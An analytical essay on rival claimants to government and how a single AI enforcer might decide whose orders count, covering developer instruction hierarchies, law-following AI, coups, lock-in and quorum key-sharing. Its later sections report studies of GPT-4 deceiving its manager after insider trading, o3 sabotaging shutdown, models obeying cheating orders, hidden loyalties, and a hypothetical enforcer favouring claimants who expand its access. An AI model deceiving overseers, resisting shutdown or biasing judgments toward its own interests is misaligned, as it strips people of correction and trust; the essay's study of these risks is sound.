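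That warning concerns one test, and a central committee could adopt another. It is still a stronger objection to a single judge than to many, since one state's bad test does limited harm. The defense of contextual judgment also has a weakness, because many existing judges exercise very little judgment. The English courts followed a minister's statement about Guaidó, and an American bank can rely on the secretary of state's certificate.

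Cole and colleagues face a more practical difficulty, which is that the committee has avoided recommending an answer on Myanmar in every session since 2021. The Assembly can put off its decision every year because so little follows from it at present. Raising the stakes might push the committee's members to decide, but it would also give each of them more reason to block a result they disliked. Someone would also have to settle what a deferral meant. If the sitting delegate's side counted as the government in the meantime, the National Unity Government could invite foreign armies into Myanmar and dispose of the country's assets abroad, simply because a committee had failed to act. If neither side counted, nobody could lawfully do those things for Myanmar.

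Clearer criteria might help, Ahlborn writes, by making decisions more predictable and giving the agencies something to follow. The World Bank already publishes its procedures for dealing with governments that came to power unconstitutionally. But the UN aims to include every state, whatever its ideology, and its membership is more varied now than when the Assembly failed to agree on criteria in 1950. Regional organizations have found it easier to adopt such rules because their members have more in common. Ahlborn concludes that letting different bodies hear different claimants is untidy but may be the only workable approach.

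Barber would keep the credentials check to its original purpose and have the Assembly use a resolution to state its view of who governs and recommend that states and organizations take that view into account. She argues that a state's freedom to choose its friends does not imply that it may decide alone what rights another government has in international law. There is a precedent in the Assembly's response to the coup in Haiti. In October 1991, less than two weeks after the coup, it demanded the return of "the legitimate government of President Jean-Bertrand Aristide."

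This has advantages over a closed committee, since members would debate in public and could be held to their votes. It would also need no change to the Charter. But in the hardest cases there may be no majority for such a resolution, and states could ignore one that passed. In August 2021 Britain's prime minister, Boris Johnson, urged governments not to recognize the Taliban one by one, but Russia recognized them on its own in July 2025. International courts need not follow the Assembly either. In June 2021 an Assembly resolution condemned the coup in Myanmar and referred to Aung San Suu Kyi and other ousted leaders as government officials. Eight months later the International Court of Justice let the army's minister speak for the country.

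## How AI systems are told whose orders count

The UN General Assembly could put off deciding who speaks for Myanmar, but an AI system has to respond to instructions as they arrive, often from several people. The companies that train these systems therefore publish rules for ranking those instructions. The rules distinguish three parties: the developer, which trains the model; the operator, a business that builds a product with it; and the user, who types requests into that product. (OpenAI calls the operator a "developer", but this report uses that word only for the company that trained the model.) These rules are the closest existing equivalent to instructions about whom an AI enforcer should obey, though nobody wrote them for a machine that polices countries.

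### Anthropic's official processes

Anthropic trains its Claude models on *Claude's Constitution*, in which Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask Claude to give the most trust to Anthropic, then to operators, then to users. The order is not strict, since an operator may restrict what Claude does for users but may not turn Claude against them. When these parties differ over safety, Anthropic's official decision-making processes have the final say. Askell and colleagues base this final say on the laws and norms that currently make Anthropic responsible for Claude, not on any special wisdom in the company.

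This is closer to a constitutional claim than to effective control. A thief who copied Claude's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, would have a working Claude but no authority over it. If Claude has strong evidence of such a theft, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorization, it should withdraw its help and become passive. It should do the same if Anthropic commits extreme misconduct through its official processes. Even then, Claude should not deceive people, sabotage their work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist retraining or shutdown.

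These instructions work better against a usurper than in a dispute over who is in charge. Suppose two groups of directors each claimed to be Anthropic's lawful board. Neither would be a thief, and each could call the other's orders unauthorized. Claude could try to work out which group was the official process, or it could treat the whole chain as compromised and stop helping both. Effective control would then matter again, because Claude is forbidden to resist retraining and the group that held the computers could retrain it to accept that group's orders. This is a drawback of Askell and colleagues' choice not to let Claude's opinion of its superiors justify resistance.

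Claude has to judge legitimacy when someone is trying to gain power. It should refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, concentrate power illegitimately. It should consider whether people widely accept the process as fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can still check the result, and whether the person is acting openly. People who seized power illegitimately used to need soldiers and officials, any of whom could refuse. AI could replace them, so Askell and colleagues want Claude to refuse where those people might have. But a model asked to help one of the two rival Ivorian presidents would have had to decide whose count was fair.

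A critic in Lawfare objects that Claude's constitution borrows the symbolic authority of public law, though it is still a corporate product over which Anthropic keeps ultimate authority. Mowshowitz, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, asks how and when Anthropic will amend it, and lists claims of authority among the open problems. These two problems are connected, because whoever won a fight for control of Anthropic could rewrite the rules Claude had used to judge the fight.

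### OpenAI's chain of command

OpenAI gives the highest authority to its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. Instructions at the highest level, which OpenAI calls root, come only from the Spec. OpenAI writes the Spec and sets boundaries, operators direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized the Spec around five values, as its *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains. Their foundation is faithfulness to human intent. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new version with the old and found the chain of command "fundamentally unchanged."

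An executive at OpenAI therefore cannot create a root-level rule just by typing one to the model. This gives some protection against a rogue insider, but OpenAI writes the Spec, so rival leaders of the company would fight over who could publish the next version.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains why the company prefers a chain of command to a model that serves humanity as it sees fit. If OpenAI trained models to obey only instructions it thought good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level." The Estrada doctrine rests on a similar reason and, like OpenAI's approach, stops working when two people claim the same position of authority.

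The Spec has rules for conflicts between instructions. In the October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025), a later instruction replaces an earlier one at the same level, and a model should default to inaction when two root-level principles conflict. The first rule suits a single user who changes her mind, but it favors whoever wrote last when two rivals give conflicting instructions. That version also bars models from adopting law enforcement as their own goal, so a model under those rules would police others only if someone with authority told it to.

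The 2026 revision adds a section on human oversight. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that a model should stay open to correction, make errors and risks visible, and not evade monitoring or shutdown. Mowshowitz adds that it should report evidence that someone has compromised the oversight itself. It also should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden act. The revision warns against models privately deciding what a person "really" wants or what a future society should choose. These rules cover how a model should behave toward its overseers, but not how it should determine which of two rivals is the overseer.

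### Microsoft's draft

In September 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct that it intends to guide its own models from 2027. The code is meant to keep humans in meaningful control, Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*. Microsoft AI opened the draft to public consultation in *Humanist AI in practice* (2026). Bishop (2026) reports in *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* that the draft bars models from resisting shutdown or hiding their reasoning.

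Neither ban specifies a final authority. Both protect human control in general, which can remain intact while two humans dispute who holds it. A shutdown rule is easier to apply in such a dispute than an obedience rule, because designers could let either rival stop the system but couldn't let both steer it in opposite directions. If the system is an enforcer, though, whichever rival expected to win without it would shut it down.

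### A board and the chief executive it dismissed

Companies have disputes over control too. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. Within five days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave, the company agreed to reinstate him and replace most of the directors who had removed him. The board had the legal power to dismiss him, but it could not run the company without the employees.

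Suppose an AI agent handles a company's payments. The board votes to remove the chief executive, who says the vote was invalid. He orders the agent to move the company's cash to a new bank, and the board orders it to leave the money where it is.

If the agent ran on Claude, the company would be the operator. Operators can give different people authority over different matters, so standing instructions that put the chief executive in charge of payments would favor him until someone changed them. But Askell and colleagues also want Claude to check consequential approvals against other information, especially when an act is irreversible, and to be skeptical of appeals to urgency or special authority. So Claude should probably hold the transfer and ask. The board wants the transfer held, but the same caution would have helped the chief executive if the board had ordered the cash moved out of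 his reach.

Under OpenAI's rules, an order's authority depends largely on how it reaches the model. Whoever controls the operator's account outranks anyone who writes as a user. If the chief executive still has the password, his order may count as the operator's, while a board resolution attached to an email counts by default as information, not as an instruction. If both sides write as users, the later order replaces the earlier one, so the chief executive can override the board by repeating his. The 2026 revision should make models apply these rules less mechanically. Under it, models should consider context carefully, and Mowshowitz reports that they should seek clarification when they need it. A model that had read the resolution would have good reason to stop and ask, but the chief executive might be the one to answer if he still has the password.

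Microsoft's ban on resisting shutdown would let an authorized person halt the agent before the money moved, but it would not settle whether the chief executive was still authorized to restart the agent.

In practice, an AI system tends to obey whoever controls the channel through which it receives orders. The person with the account, the password or the right to edit the standing instructions therefore starts with an advantage, much as Myanmar's junta did at the International Court of Justice because the embassy in Brussels obeyed it. Companies can tolerate this because someone else can correct it. In Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, a director or shareholder can ask the Court of Chancery to decide whether an officer was validly removed, and the court can order both sides to leave things as they are until it rules. The AI agent only has to avoid doing irreversible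 damage before the judgment.

Rival governments have no such court above them. If a council of states controlled the enforcer and two delegations claimed the deciding seat, a rule requiring the enforcer to pause and ask would need to specify whom to ask.

### Following the law instead of a person

Several proposals would limit what any controller can order by requiring AI systems to follow public law. O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Law-Following AI* that AI agents in high-stakes settings, above all in government, should serve the people they work for only within the law. The agents would refuse illegal orders, including those that violate core parts of constitutional and criminal law. The law would place this duty directly on the agents, without having to give them rights.

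Like Anthropic's rule on seizing power, the proposal responds to the worry that obedient machines could replace people who might refuse. Earlier scholars mostly imagined translating a few rules into computer code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that current models can read and reason about laws in ordinary language, so developers could hold an agent to a much wider range of laws.

Law-following works best when an order is illegal whoever gives it. A law-following security system, for example, should refuse to fire on peaceful protesters whether the order comes from a president or his rival. Law-following works less well when an order's legality depends on who holds office. An agent that deferred to the country's highest court would have served Gbagbo in Côte d'Ivoire from December 2010 and changed sides in May 2011, when the Constitutional Council reversed itself. In Venezuela it would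 have sided with Maduro throughout. Those who thought the judges in either country were doing the incumbent's bidding would say the agent had helped him break the law. An agent that did not defer to the courts would have to interpret the constitution itself.

Revolutions are harder still. An agent bound to the old constitution would resist every revolution, even one that most of the population supported. If the agent could accept a new constitution, it would need a rule for deciding when the new one had replaced the old.

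Maas and Olasunkanmi (2025), in *Treaty-Following AI*, apply a similar idea to relations between states. Governments would agree on a treaty text and commit to deploying only agents that refuse instructions to breach it. In all other matters, each agent would still serve the state that deployed it. If the design worked, other states would have less need to trust that state's good faith, because its agents would not carry out a breach.

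Treaties outlast the governments that sign them, so a general who seized power could not release the agents from the treaty just by announcing that his predecessor had signed it. But he could try to withdraw from the treaty, and then someone would have to decide whether his signature counted. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) presumes that heads of state, heads of government and foreign ministers can speak for their states, but it gives no way to determine who holds those offices. Even within the limits of the treaty, an agent would still receive conflicting lawful orders from both claimants.

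Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, are more concerned with preventing one person from commanding all the machines. They describe three ways in which AI could help a small group to seize power:

- A leader could replace people who might refuse orders with AI systems loyal to him alone.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into systems that appear to serve everyone, and those systems could pass it on to the systems that they help to build.
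- A few people could have exclusive access to AI that is unusually good at planning, weapons design or hacking.

They recommend that developers write rules against assisting coups, audit models for hidden loyalties, and share powerful capabilities with several parties. They also recommend that governments increase oversight of the leading AI projects, forbid partisan use of government AI, and buy military AI from more than one supplier.

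These measures depend on a working definition of a coup. In The Gambia in January 2017, Jammeh could have called the foreign troops' arrival a coup on Barrow's behalf, and Barrow could have called Jammeh's refusal to leave a coup too. Davidson and colleagues' rules would be more useful against a secret plot than in a dispute like this, where both sides publicly claim the office.

Their advice to spread control among several parties doesn't depend on settling who governs. It comes closest to the current system of many recognizing states, because a claimant rejected by one AI system might still get help from another. But it could also arm both sides, as foreign backers did in Libya, and it assumes several systems of comparable strength. With a single enforcer, a rejected claimant would have no other system to turn to, although the enforcer's designers could still audit it for hidden loyalties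 and divide the authority to command it.

### Verdicts and conduct

Written rules describe how models are meant to behave, but OpenAI concedes that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec," as KIberblick notes. Separate experiments have tested how models answer questions about contested authority and how they behave when they can act.

Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2024), in *This Land is {Your, My} Land*, asked language models which country disputed territories belong to. Their dataset covers 251 territories, with multiple-choice questions in each claimant's language, 49 languages in all. For the Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, they asked in Chinese, Tagalog and Vietnamese, among others. The models often answered inconsistently across languages, whereas a multilingual person would presumably give the same answer in each. The researchers also measured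 how far the models' answers favored the country whose language the question was in.

A territorial dispute is not a dispute over who governs a state, and the models tested are now old. The result is still a reason not to expect one model to have one view. A single model can produce its own split recognition because its answer can depend on the language of the question instead of on evidence about the claimants. If an enforcer had the same fault, rivals would learn to use the language that favored them.

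Giving models sources in several languages seems to reduce the problem. In a follow-up, *Multilingual Retrieval Augmented Generation for Culturally-Sensitive Tasks* (2025), Li and other colleagues gave models Wikipedia passages about the disputed territories. Passages in several languages made the answers more consistent and less biased than passages only in the language of the question. However, someone still has to choose the passages.

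Language also affects how models rate leaders. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* (Guzman Piedrahita et al., 2025) found that models generally favored democratic values and leaders but were more favorable to authoritarian figures in Mandarin than in English. These ratings are closer to the question of recognition because they concern people who hold power. But approving of a leader is different from accepting that he governs, as many states' treatment of Maduro showed.

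In those experiments, the models only had to give an answer. *Large Language Models can Strategically Deceive their Users when Put Under Pressure* (Scheurer, Balesni and Hobbhahn, 2023) describes an experiment in which GPT-4 acted as a stock trader in a simulated company. It was told that management disapproved of insider trading, then received a tip about a merger, along with messages about the firm's poor results. In about three-quarters of runs it traded on the tip, and it usually hid the real reason from its manager. It often acknowledged in its reasoning that the information was confidential but traded on it anyway.

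Köbis and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested obedience to bad orders more directly. People could earn more by misreporting a die roll, and they could delegate the report to a human or a language model. When told to cheat outright, the models obeyed more often than the human agents did, even though the humans stood to gain by obeying. Misreporting a die roll is very different from helping with a coup, but the finding supports the fear behind law-following AI that machines may remove a check that human subordinates provide.

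Models have also disobeyed legitimate orders. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models simple math problems and warned them partway through that the computer would soon shut down. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 runs. When the researchers added an explicit instruction to allow the shutdown, o3 still sabotaged it in 7. Clear instructions helped a great deal, but in those seven runs the model overrode the only authority present.

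Models can fail to follow the order of authority even in much simpler tasks. *Control Illusion* (Geng et al., 2025) tested six models on pairs of conflicting instructions, one from the operator's level and one from the user's. A program could check which instruction a model followed, such as whether it wrote in capitals or in lower case. The models did not reliably follow the higher-ranking instruction, and they favored some kinds of instruction regardless of rank. They were more reliable when the prompt described the difference in rank as one between a boss and a subordinate or between an expert and a novice. If that tendency persists in newer models, a dismissed chief executive might have more influence over a model by sounding like the boss than by keeping the password.

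## What a single AI verdict would lose and gain

Even if an AI enforcer ranked its orders perfectly, it would differ from every recognizer described so far, because no claimant could resist its decision and no other recognizer could offset it. Nobody has built one, so we can only infer its behavior from human cases. Some of the most useful cases come from inside the United States, where the federal government has had to decide which of two rival governments ruled a state, and neither rival could have resisted the federal army.

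### How a verdict changes the facts

Rhode Island had two governments in 1842. The older one ruled under a royal charter of 1663 that had no amendment procedure. Its opponents held their own convention, declared that a majority had ratified a new constitution, and elected Thomas Wilson Dorr governor. The charter government imposed martial law and asked President John Tyler for help. Tyler recognized its governor and prepared to call out the militia. In *Luther v. Borden* (1849), Chief Justice Roger Taney wrote for the US Supreme Court that news of Tyler's decision had been enough to end the armed resistance.

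Recognition can shift control even without a threat of force. Caracas Chronicles' *Why Recognizing González Urrutia as President Won’t Work* (2024) was skeptical about recognizing Venezuela's opposition candidate, but said a joint decision by all the great powers might be different. Officials loyal to Maduro would then know which side to defect to, and could defect together.

An enforcer's verdict would have both effects, making effective control a poor way to catch mistakes. Today a state that backs the wrong claimant often finds out when he fails to take control of the country. Suppose, with invented figures, that rightly chosen claimants end up in control 80 percent of the time and wrongly chosen ones 40 percent. The chosen claimant's success then doubles the odds that the choice was right (80 divided by 40), and his failure cuts those odds to a third (20 divided by 60). With an enforcer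 behind them, both kinds of claimant would end up in control nearly every time. The ratio for success would be close to 1, so a claimant's success would be almost no evidence that he had deserved the enforcer's support.

The enforcer could consider only who held control before it acted, much as Taft looked back at Tinoco's rule. That would help with the first verdict but not with a later review. Constitutional evidence can also change after the event. The Ivorian Constitutional Council, for example, declared Ouattara president only after Gbagbo's arrest.

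An enforcer that strictly applied the requirement of autonomy might have to disqualify the claimant it had just installed. Pavlopoulos gives the Free Provisional Government of Kuwait, which Iraq set up after invading in 1990, as an example of a puppet that could not count as a government. A claimant who ruled only because an enforcer held off his rivals would be open to the same objection.

### Nowhere else to go

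A claimant whom one government rejects can now try another. Maduro kept the support of Russia and China when the United States stopped recognizing him, and Haftar found armies willing to help him though he had no formal recognition. With a single enforcer, the rejected claimant would have nobody else to ask, and the winner would have less reason to compromise. Venezuela's government and opposition reached an agreement over the gold in London because neither could get it alone.

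Rhode Island is a partial counterexample. The charter government had the president's support and had beaten Dorr, but it still had to govern people who had wanted a change. It called its own convention, and a new constitution took effect in May 1843. Domestic discontent could likewise push an enforcer's chosen government toward compromise, unless the enforcer also suppressed the protests.

The greatest gain to weigh against this loss is that rival governments could no longer each invite foreign armies to fight for them. Turkey and Egypt could not have come close to fighting over Libya if one enforcer had controlled who crossed the border. An enforcer might also have shortened the war in Yemen, where near-unanimous recognition of Hadi did not dislodge the Houthis. A quick verdict, even for the wrong side, could have been better for many Yemenis than seven years of war, provided the winner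 did not use the enforcer's protection to take revenge.

Part of that gain does not require a verdict, because the enforcer could keep every foreign army out of a country with two claimants to government. That would have been enough in Libya, but in The Gambia it would have stopped the West African troops at the border and left Jammeh in office.

### Obey or refuse

Germany could call Guaidó interim president while accepting that Maduro still ran the country. An AI enforcer given two conflicting orders about troops has no middle position like that. Even if it left embassies and bank accounts to the countries where they are, it would have fewer partial answers available for anything it had to enforce itself.

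Designers could make verdicts provisional, with an expiry date, but people would still act on them. If the losing side's army disbands after the first ruling, it will not reassemble when the ruling lapses. Caracas Chronicles describes recognition as a consequential step that even great powers find hard to take back, although the United States eventually reversed itself on Venezuela.

A single verdict would offset this loss with a gain in legal certainty, which Cole and colleagues put at the center of their case for a single answer. Taney pointed out that if the Supreme Court decided in 1849 that the charter government had lost its authority years before, the laws that government had passed since then would be void, its taxes wrongly collected, and its courts' sentences null. A prompt verdict from an enforcer would spare people such upheaval.

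But a single verdict provides certainty only if it doesn't change. Each time the enforcer corrected a mistake, it would cast doubt on contracts and court judgments based on its earlier answer, so a system designed for certainty would have a reason not to correct itself. After the Civil War, American courts avoided this problem by upholding the ordinary acts of Confederate state governments without accepting those governments as lawful. Any recognizer could do the same, so some of the certainty is available without a single verdict.

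Speed would help most when a dispute blocks money that people need. The IMF suspended its dealings with Venezuela for seven years, whereas an enforcer might have named a government within a day. But in the first days after an election, the least evidence is available and the claimants have had the least time to challenge each other's documents. An enforcer that decided quickly would be wrong more often, and its force would make those mistakes hard to reverse.

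### One rule for every country

States recognize governments inconsistently, in ways that are hard to defend. They kept recognizing Aristide in Haiti after soldiers removed him, but generally accepted it when the army removed Morsi in Egypt. An AI enforcer might treat such cases alike.

Research on courts offers some evidence of how an AI's verdicts might differ from people's. *Judge AI* (Posner and Saran, 2025) repeated with GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. In a simulated appeal in a war crimes case, the experimenters varied how sympathetic the defendant seemed and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions, but sympathy did not. In the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, Posner explained that the human judges had let the defendant's good or bad qualities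 influence them at the margins. GPT-4o is an old model by now, and the case came with settled facts and a body of law, both of which rival claimants to a government usually dispute.

Consistency also helps only if the rule is good, and even sensible rules of recognition can have bad results. Pavlopoulos points out that if any regime that violates human rights were denied the status of government, the state might escape responsibility for those violations, because they would no longer be its government's acts. If one state adopted that rule, others could ignore it, but a single AI enforcer would apply it to every country, and the victims would have no other forum with a different rule.

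### Everyone aims at the same judge

When one body has the power to settle a contest, the contest moves to that body, as it did in South Carolina's 1876 election for governor. The Democrat, Wade Hampton, beat the Republican incumbent, Daniel Chamberlain, by 92,261 votes to 91,127 on the face of the returns. Armed Democrats had tried to keep Black men from voting, and some had voted at several polling places. Edgefield County alone reported 2,000 more votes than it had eligible voters, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia's *Election of 1876*.

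The state House of Representatives had the authority to decide who had won, so both parties fought over who belonged to it. A Republican board of canvassers threw out the returns from Edgefield and Laurens counties, which gave the Republicans the House. The Democrats walked out, added the excluded members, declared themselves the House, and forced their way back into the building. For four months the state had two legislatures passing laws and two men acting as governor.

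With an AI enforcer, every claimant in the world would have the same target. A claimant who deceives one foreign ministry today gains an embassy and perhaps some bank accounts, but deceiving the enforcer would gain him a country, so he could justify spending far more on forging documents, bribing the engineers, or breaking into the system. If he had a copy of the model, or a closely related one, he could also test thousands of versions of a dossier and submit the one that worked best, which nobody can do with a foreign minister. Posner and Saran's result suggests that such a dossier would contain false precedents rather than appeals for sympathy.

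A single system is easier to guard than the foreign ministries of 193 states, many of which have poor security. Governments could pool their experts and money to protect it. But a successful attack on one weak ministry does little harm, while a successful attack on the single system could decide the verdict. Many judges can also average out some of one another's mistakes, as long as they don't all make the same ones.

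### A judge with a stake in the result

States have often favored the claimant who suited them. France continued to recognize Bazoum in Niger and also relied on his consent to justify keeping troops there. The United States withheld recognition from Obregón until it had reached an understanding with him about oil and land.

An AI system would have no oil companies or voters to please. If its designers gave it no other interests, it could be a fairer judge than most states. But its work could give it a stake in who wins. Suppose the system also enforces rules, and its goal is to keep violations as low as possible. One claimant promises it full access to the country's communications, and the other promises to restrict its access. The first claimant would make the goal easier to reach, so the system might rate that claimant's evidence more generously, even if it didn't want power for its own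 sake.

The enforcer's conflict of interest would be sharpest in a dispute over who controls it, if one claimant intended to switch it off. OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in most of its test runs, even though its only task was to solve math problems. A human judge with a stake in a case would step aside for a colleague, but a single enforcer would have no colleague, so its designers would need to send such disputes elsewhere.

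Foreign states could discount France's judgment about Niger and reach their own. But if an enforcer's judgment were biased in its own favor, people might see the bias and still have to live with the result.

### An early mistake that lasts

In the US Supreme Court case *Luther v. Borden*, Justice Levi Woodbury wrote separately but agreed with his colleagues that judges should not choose between Rhode Island's rival governments. He reasoned that if a political body chose wrongly, new elections could often correct the mistake within a month, but undoing a judge's mistake might take a revolution. He warned that judges with the last word in such disputes would become "a new sovereign power in the republic." An AI enforcer would have more power than those judges, because it could also stop a revolution against its decision.

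Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman examine how long such power might last in *AGI and Lock-In* (2022). AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI able to do almost any intellectual work that people do. In their definition, some feature of the world becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was notably uncertain before a certain moment and is much less uncertain afterward. William MacAskill restates their argument in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. A dominant power that wanted to make a constitution permanent could proceed in four steps:

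1. It trains an AGI to understand the constitution and to have enforcing it as its goal.
2. It gives the AGI the means of enforcement. Military and police machines obey the constitution, refer disputes about it to the AGI, and prevent anyone from building machines with other loyalties.
3. It stores copies of the AGI in several places, so that no single accident or attack can destroy it.
4. As later versions learn and change, it reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals.

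MacAskill compares the last step to asking Madison and Hamilton in person what the US Constitution means. For recognition, that would be a strength but also a weakness, since if the original AGI had accepted the wrong group as its controller, checking later versions against it would confirm the mistake.

MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, write that a global government would face no competing states, so its constitution could last for an extremely long time. Competition has helped end many mistaken recognitions. For example, Habré held Chad's seat at the UN until Déby's forces drove him out of N'Djamena, and other governments then dealt with the new ruler. MacAskill and Moorhouse also observe that a regime can never be sure its human supporters will stay loyal, but could be much surer of the loyalty of AI supporters.

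A temporary mistake can become permanent. MacAskill imagines leaders who can secure their power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure the next 20, and those to secure the next 40, until nobody can remove them. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity." A wrongly recognized government could use its first years the same way if an enforcer protected it.

How long the damage lasts depends on what the enforcer gets wrong. If it backs the wrong president of one country, the people there may suffer for decades, but MacAskill considers the survival of any particular regime much less important than that of its values. If it accepts the wrong person or group as its own controller, that controller could rewrite the rules for every later dispute, and the mistake would spread to countries that were not part of the original one.

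All this assumes that engineers can give an AI system a goal and keep it fixed, which they cannot yet do reliably. A lasting verdict would also preserve a good answer. MacAskill notes that the liberal values in the US Constitution have survived in recognizable form for more than 250 years. He also thinks that AGI-enforced treaties could be useful without lasting forever. An enforcer whose authority expired after ten years would give people a chance to correct a mistake, if it was clear who had the right to renew that authority.

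### Why not abstain?

One reply to these objections is that the enforcer could decline to choose and let each country settle its own dispute. The Supreme Court tried this in *Luther v. Borden*. The case began when the charter government's militia broke into the house of Martin Luther, one of Dorr's supporters. Luther sued the militiamen, arguing that they had acted for a government that was no longer lawful. The Court held that the choice between the two governments belonged to Congress and the president. Tyler had already backed the charter government, so the militiamen won.

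South Carolina shows how federal restraint can decide a contest more directly. After Rutherford Hayes became president in March 1877, he adopted a hands-off policy toward the South. Chamberlain knew that the federal government would no longer keep him in office and resigned in April, according to the South Carolina Encyclopedia. In Louisiana, Stephen Packard's claim to be governor rested on the votes of newly enfranchised Black citizens, and it essentially ended when the federal troops withdrew, according to 64 Parishes, a Louisiana history publication. Hayes did not have to rule that the Democrats had won either election. Once he stood aside, the side with more armed men no longer had to prove that it had won. South Carolina did not elect another Republican governor until 1974.

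Abstention helps whoever would prevail without the enforcer, usually the claimant who commands the local army and police. That is not always the man with the title, since Chamberlain and Packard both claimed office as governor. Abstention can also help whoever already holds the thing in dispute. Kyaw Moe Tun keeps Myanmar's UN seat because the Credentials Committee keeps postponing its decision, and a frozen bank account tends to hurt the government in power.

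An enforcer would find it even harder than Hayes did to stand aside, because it would have other rules to enforce in the meantime. Continuing to prevent armed rebellion would protect the claimant in the palace, while suspending that rule during the dispute would help whoever could raise an army fastest. The enforcer could try to be fair by organizing a new election, but it would have to decide who could vote and who would count the ballots, and either choice could favor one side.

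### Giving the enforcer a smaller job

A better reply is to limit the enforcer's role, perhaps to enforcing one treaty against nuclear war, and leave everything else to states. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes something close to this for agents that states deploy themselves. The enforcer would then never have to settle disputes over embassies, gold and UN seats, and states could go on recognizing different claimants.

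How often the enforcer must choose between rival governments depends as much on the wording of its rules as on their number. If it must stop every nuclear launch, it can refuse both claimants without deciding which one governs. But a rule that allows a country's lawful government to launch in self-defense requires the enforcer to identify that government, possibly within minutes. Designers could avoid many verdicts by writing prohibitions that apply to everyone.

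A small job does not keep rivals from turning up, however. In 2024 two sets of credentials for Venezuela reached the international funds that compensate victims of oil spills from tankers, as IOPC Funds (2024) reported. An ambassador with authority from Maduro's foreign minister had signed one, and Dinorah Figuera had signed the other as president of the National Assembly. The funds' credentials committee agreed unanimously that it was not its function to decide which government was legitimate. A body that pays for oil spills can afford to say so, but an enforcer could not always do the same. Four kinds of contest would remain even under a narrow mandate:

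- Permission would still matter wherever the rules require a government's consent. One claimant may admit inspectors to a weapons site while the other orders them out.
- A country may leave a treaty, or accept a change to it, only through its government. If one claimant announces that the country is withdrawing, the enforcer must know whether it is still bound.
- Dangerous materials need a custodian. In a civil war, both claimants may demand that the enforcer return the same warheads to them, and it cannot satisfy both.
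- The enforcer would still take orders from someone, so two groups could claim to be its controller.

Designers could reduce the first three with careful drafting. They could require inspections whatever the local government says, bar withdrawal during a dispute over who governs, and have the enforcer keep the warheads itself until the dispute ends. Each change would give the enforcer more power, which makes a fight over who controls it more dangerous. MacAskill also warns that a world that starts by committing to a few minimal norms could slide into more thorough lock-in, so a narrow mandate may widen.

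Giving the enforcer a narrow mandate does not settle who controls it. A system powerful enough to stop a nuclear war could also do much else, and whoever took control of it would have strong reasons to expand its mandate.

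## How a quorum could direct one enforcer

Many judges could still decide who controls a single enforcer. The enforcer would hold a list of n voters, which might be states, courts or other bodies, and would accept a controller only after k of them had approved the same one. With ten voters and a threshold of seven, a claimant would need seven approvals before it could give orders. Cryptographers and computer scientists have worked out the mathematics of such approvals. Who belongs on the list is a separate dispute, so this section assumes for now that everyone accepts the same list.

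### Dividing a key

The enforcer could check approvals using a digital signature, a code that anyone can verify but only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone who had the whole key could command the enforcer without anyone else's approval, so its designers would want to divide the key among the voters.

Ordinary locks are a poor way to enforce a quorum. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet to open only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

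Shamir's solution uses points on a curve. Suppose the secret is the number 5 and any two holders should be able to recover it. Draw a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 5, such as y = 5 + 3x, and give each holder one point on it: 8 at x = 1, 11 at x = 2, 14 at x = 3. Two holders can draw the line through their points and read off the 5. One holder learns nothing, because a line through a single point can cross the axis anywhere. For a larger threshold, a random polynomial replaces the line:

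q(x) = D + a₁x + a₂x² + … + aₖ₋₁xᵏ⁻¹

Here D is the key, and holder number i receives the value q(i). Any k values determine the polynomial and so reveal D, while k − 1 values leave every possible D equally likely. (For this to hold exactly, Shamir does the arithmetic with remainders after division by a large prime number.)

Some holders can have more pieces than others. In Shamir's example of a company that requires three pieces to sign a check, the president holds three, each vice-president two and each other executive one, so the president can sign alone. The holders can also switch to a new curve with the same D, which makes any stolen pieces of the old curve useless.

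One weakness of splitting the key is that the machine that combines the pieces could keep a copy of it. Shamir imagined a device that destroyed the key after every signature. A later technique, threshold signing, lets the holders sign jointly without anyone assembling the key, and blockchains already use it widely, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Neither method protects the enforcer itself, because someone who could access its computers and retrain it would not need the key.

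### How many approvals are enough

To protect a key against both loss and theft, Shamir suggests requiring a bare majority of its pieces, such as six of eleven, to rebuild it. The owners can then lose five pieces and still rebuild the key, while a thief who steals five of the remaining six cannot. A bare majority gives much less protection against a voter who helps both sides. Any two groups of six drawn from eleven people share at least one member, and if that member approves both claimants, each can reach six approvals.

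An enforcer that saw every vote at once could reject the double vote. But a worldwide enforcer would have ships, aircraft and computers in many places, and a claimant might cut some of them off from the rest. He could then show those units his approvals while his rival showed the others a different set, and each would command part of the force.

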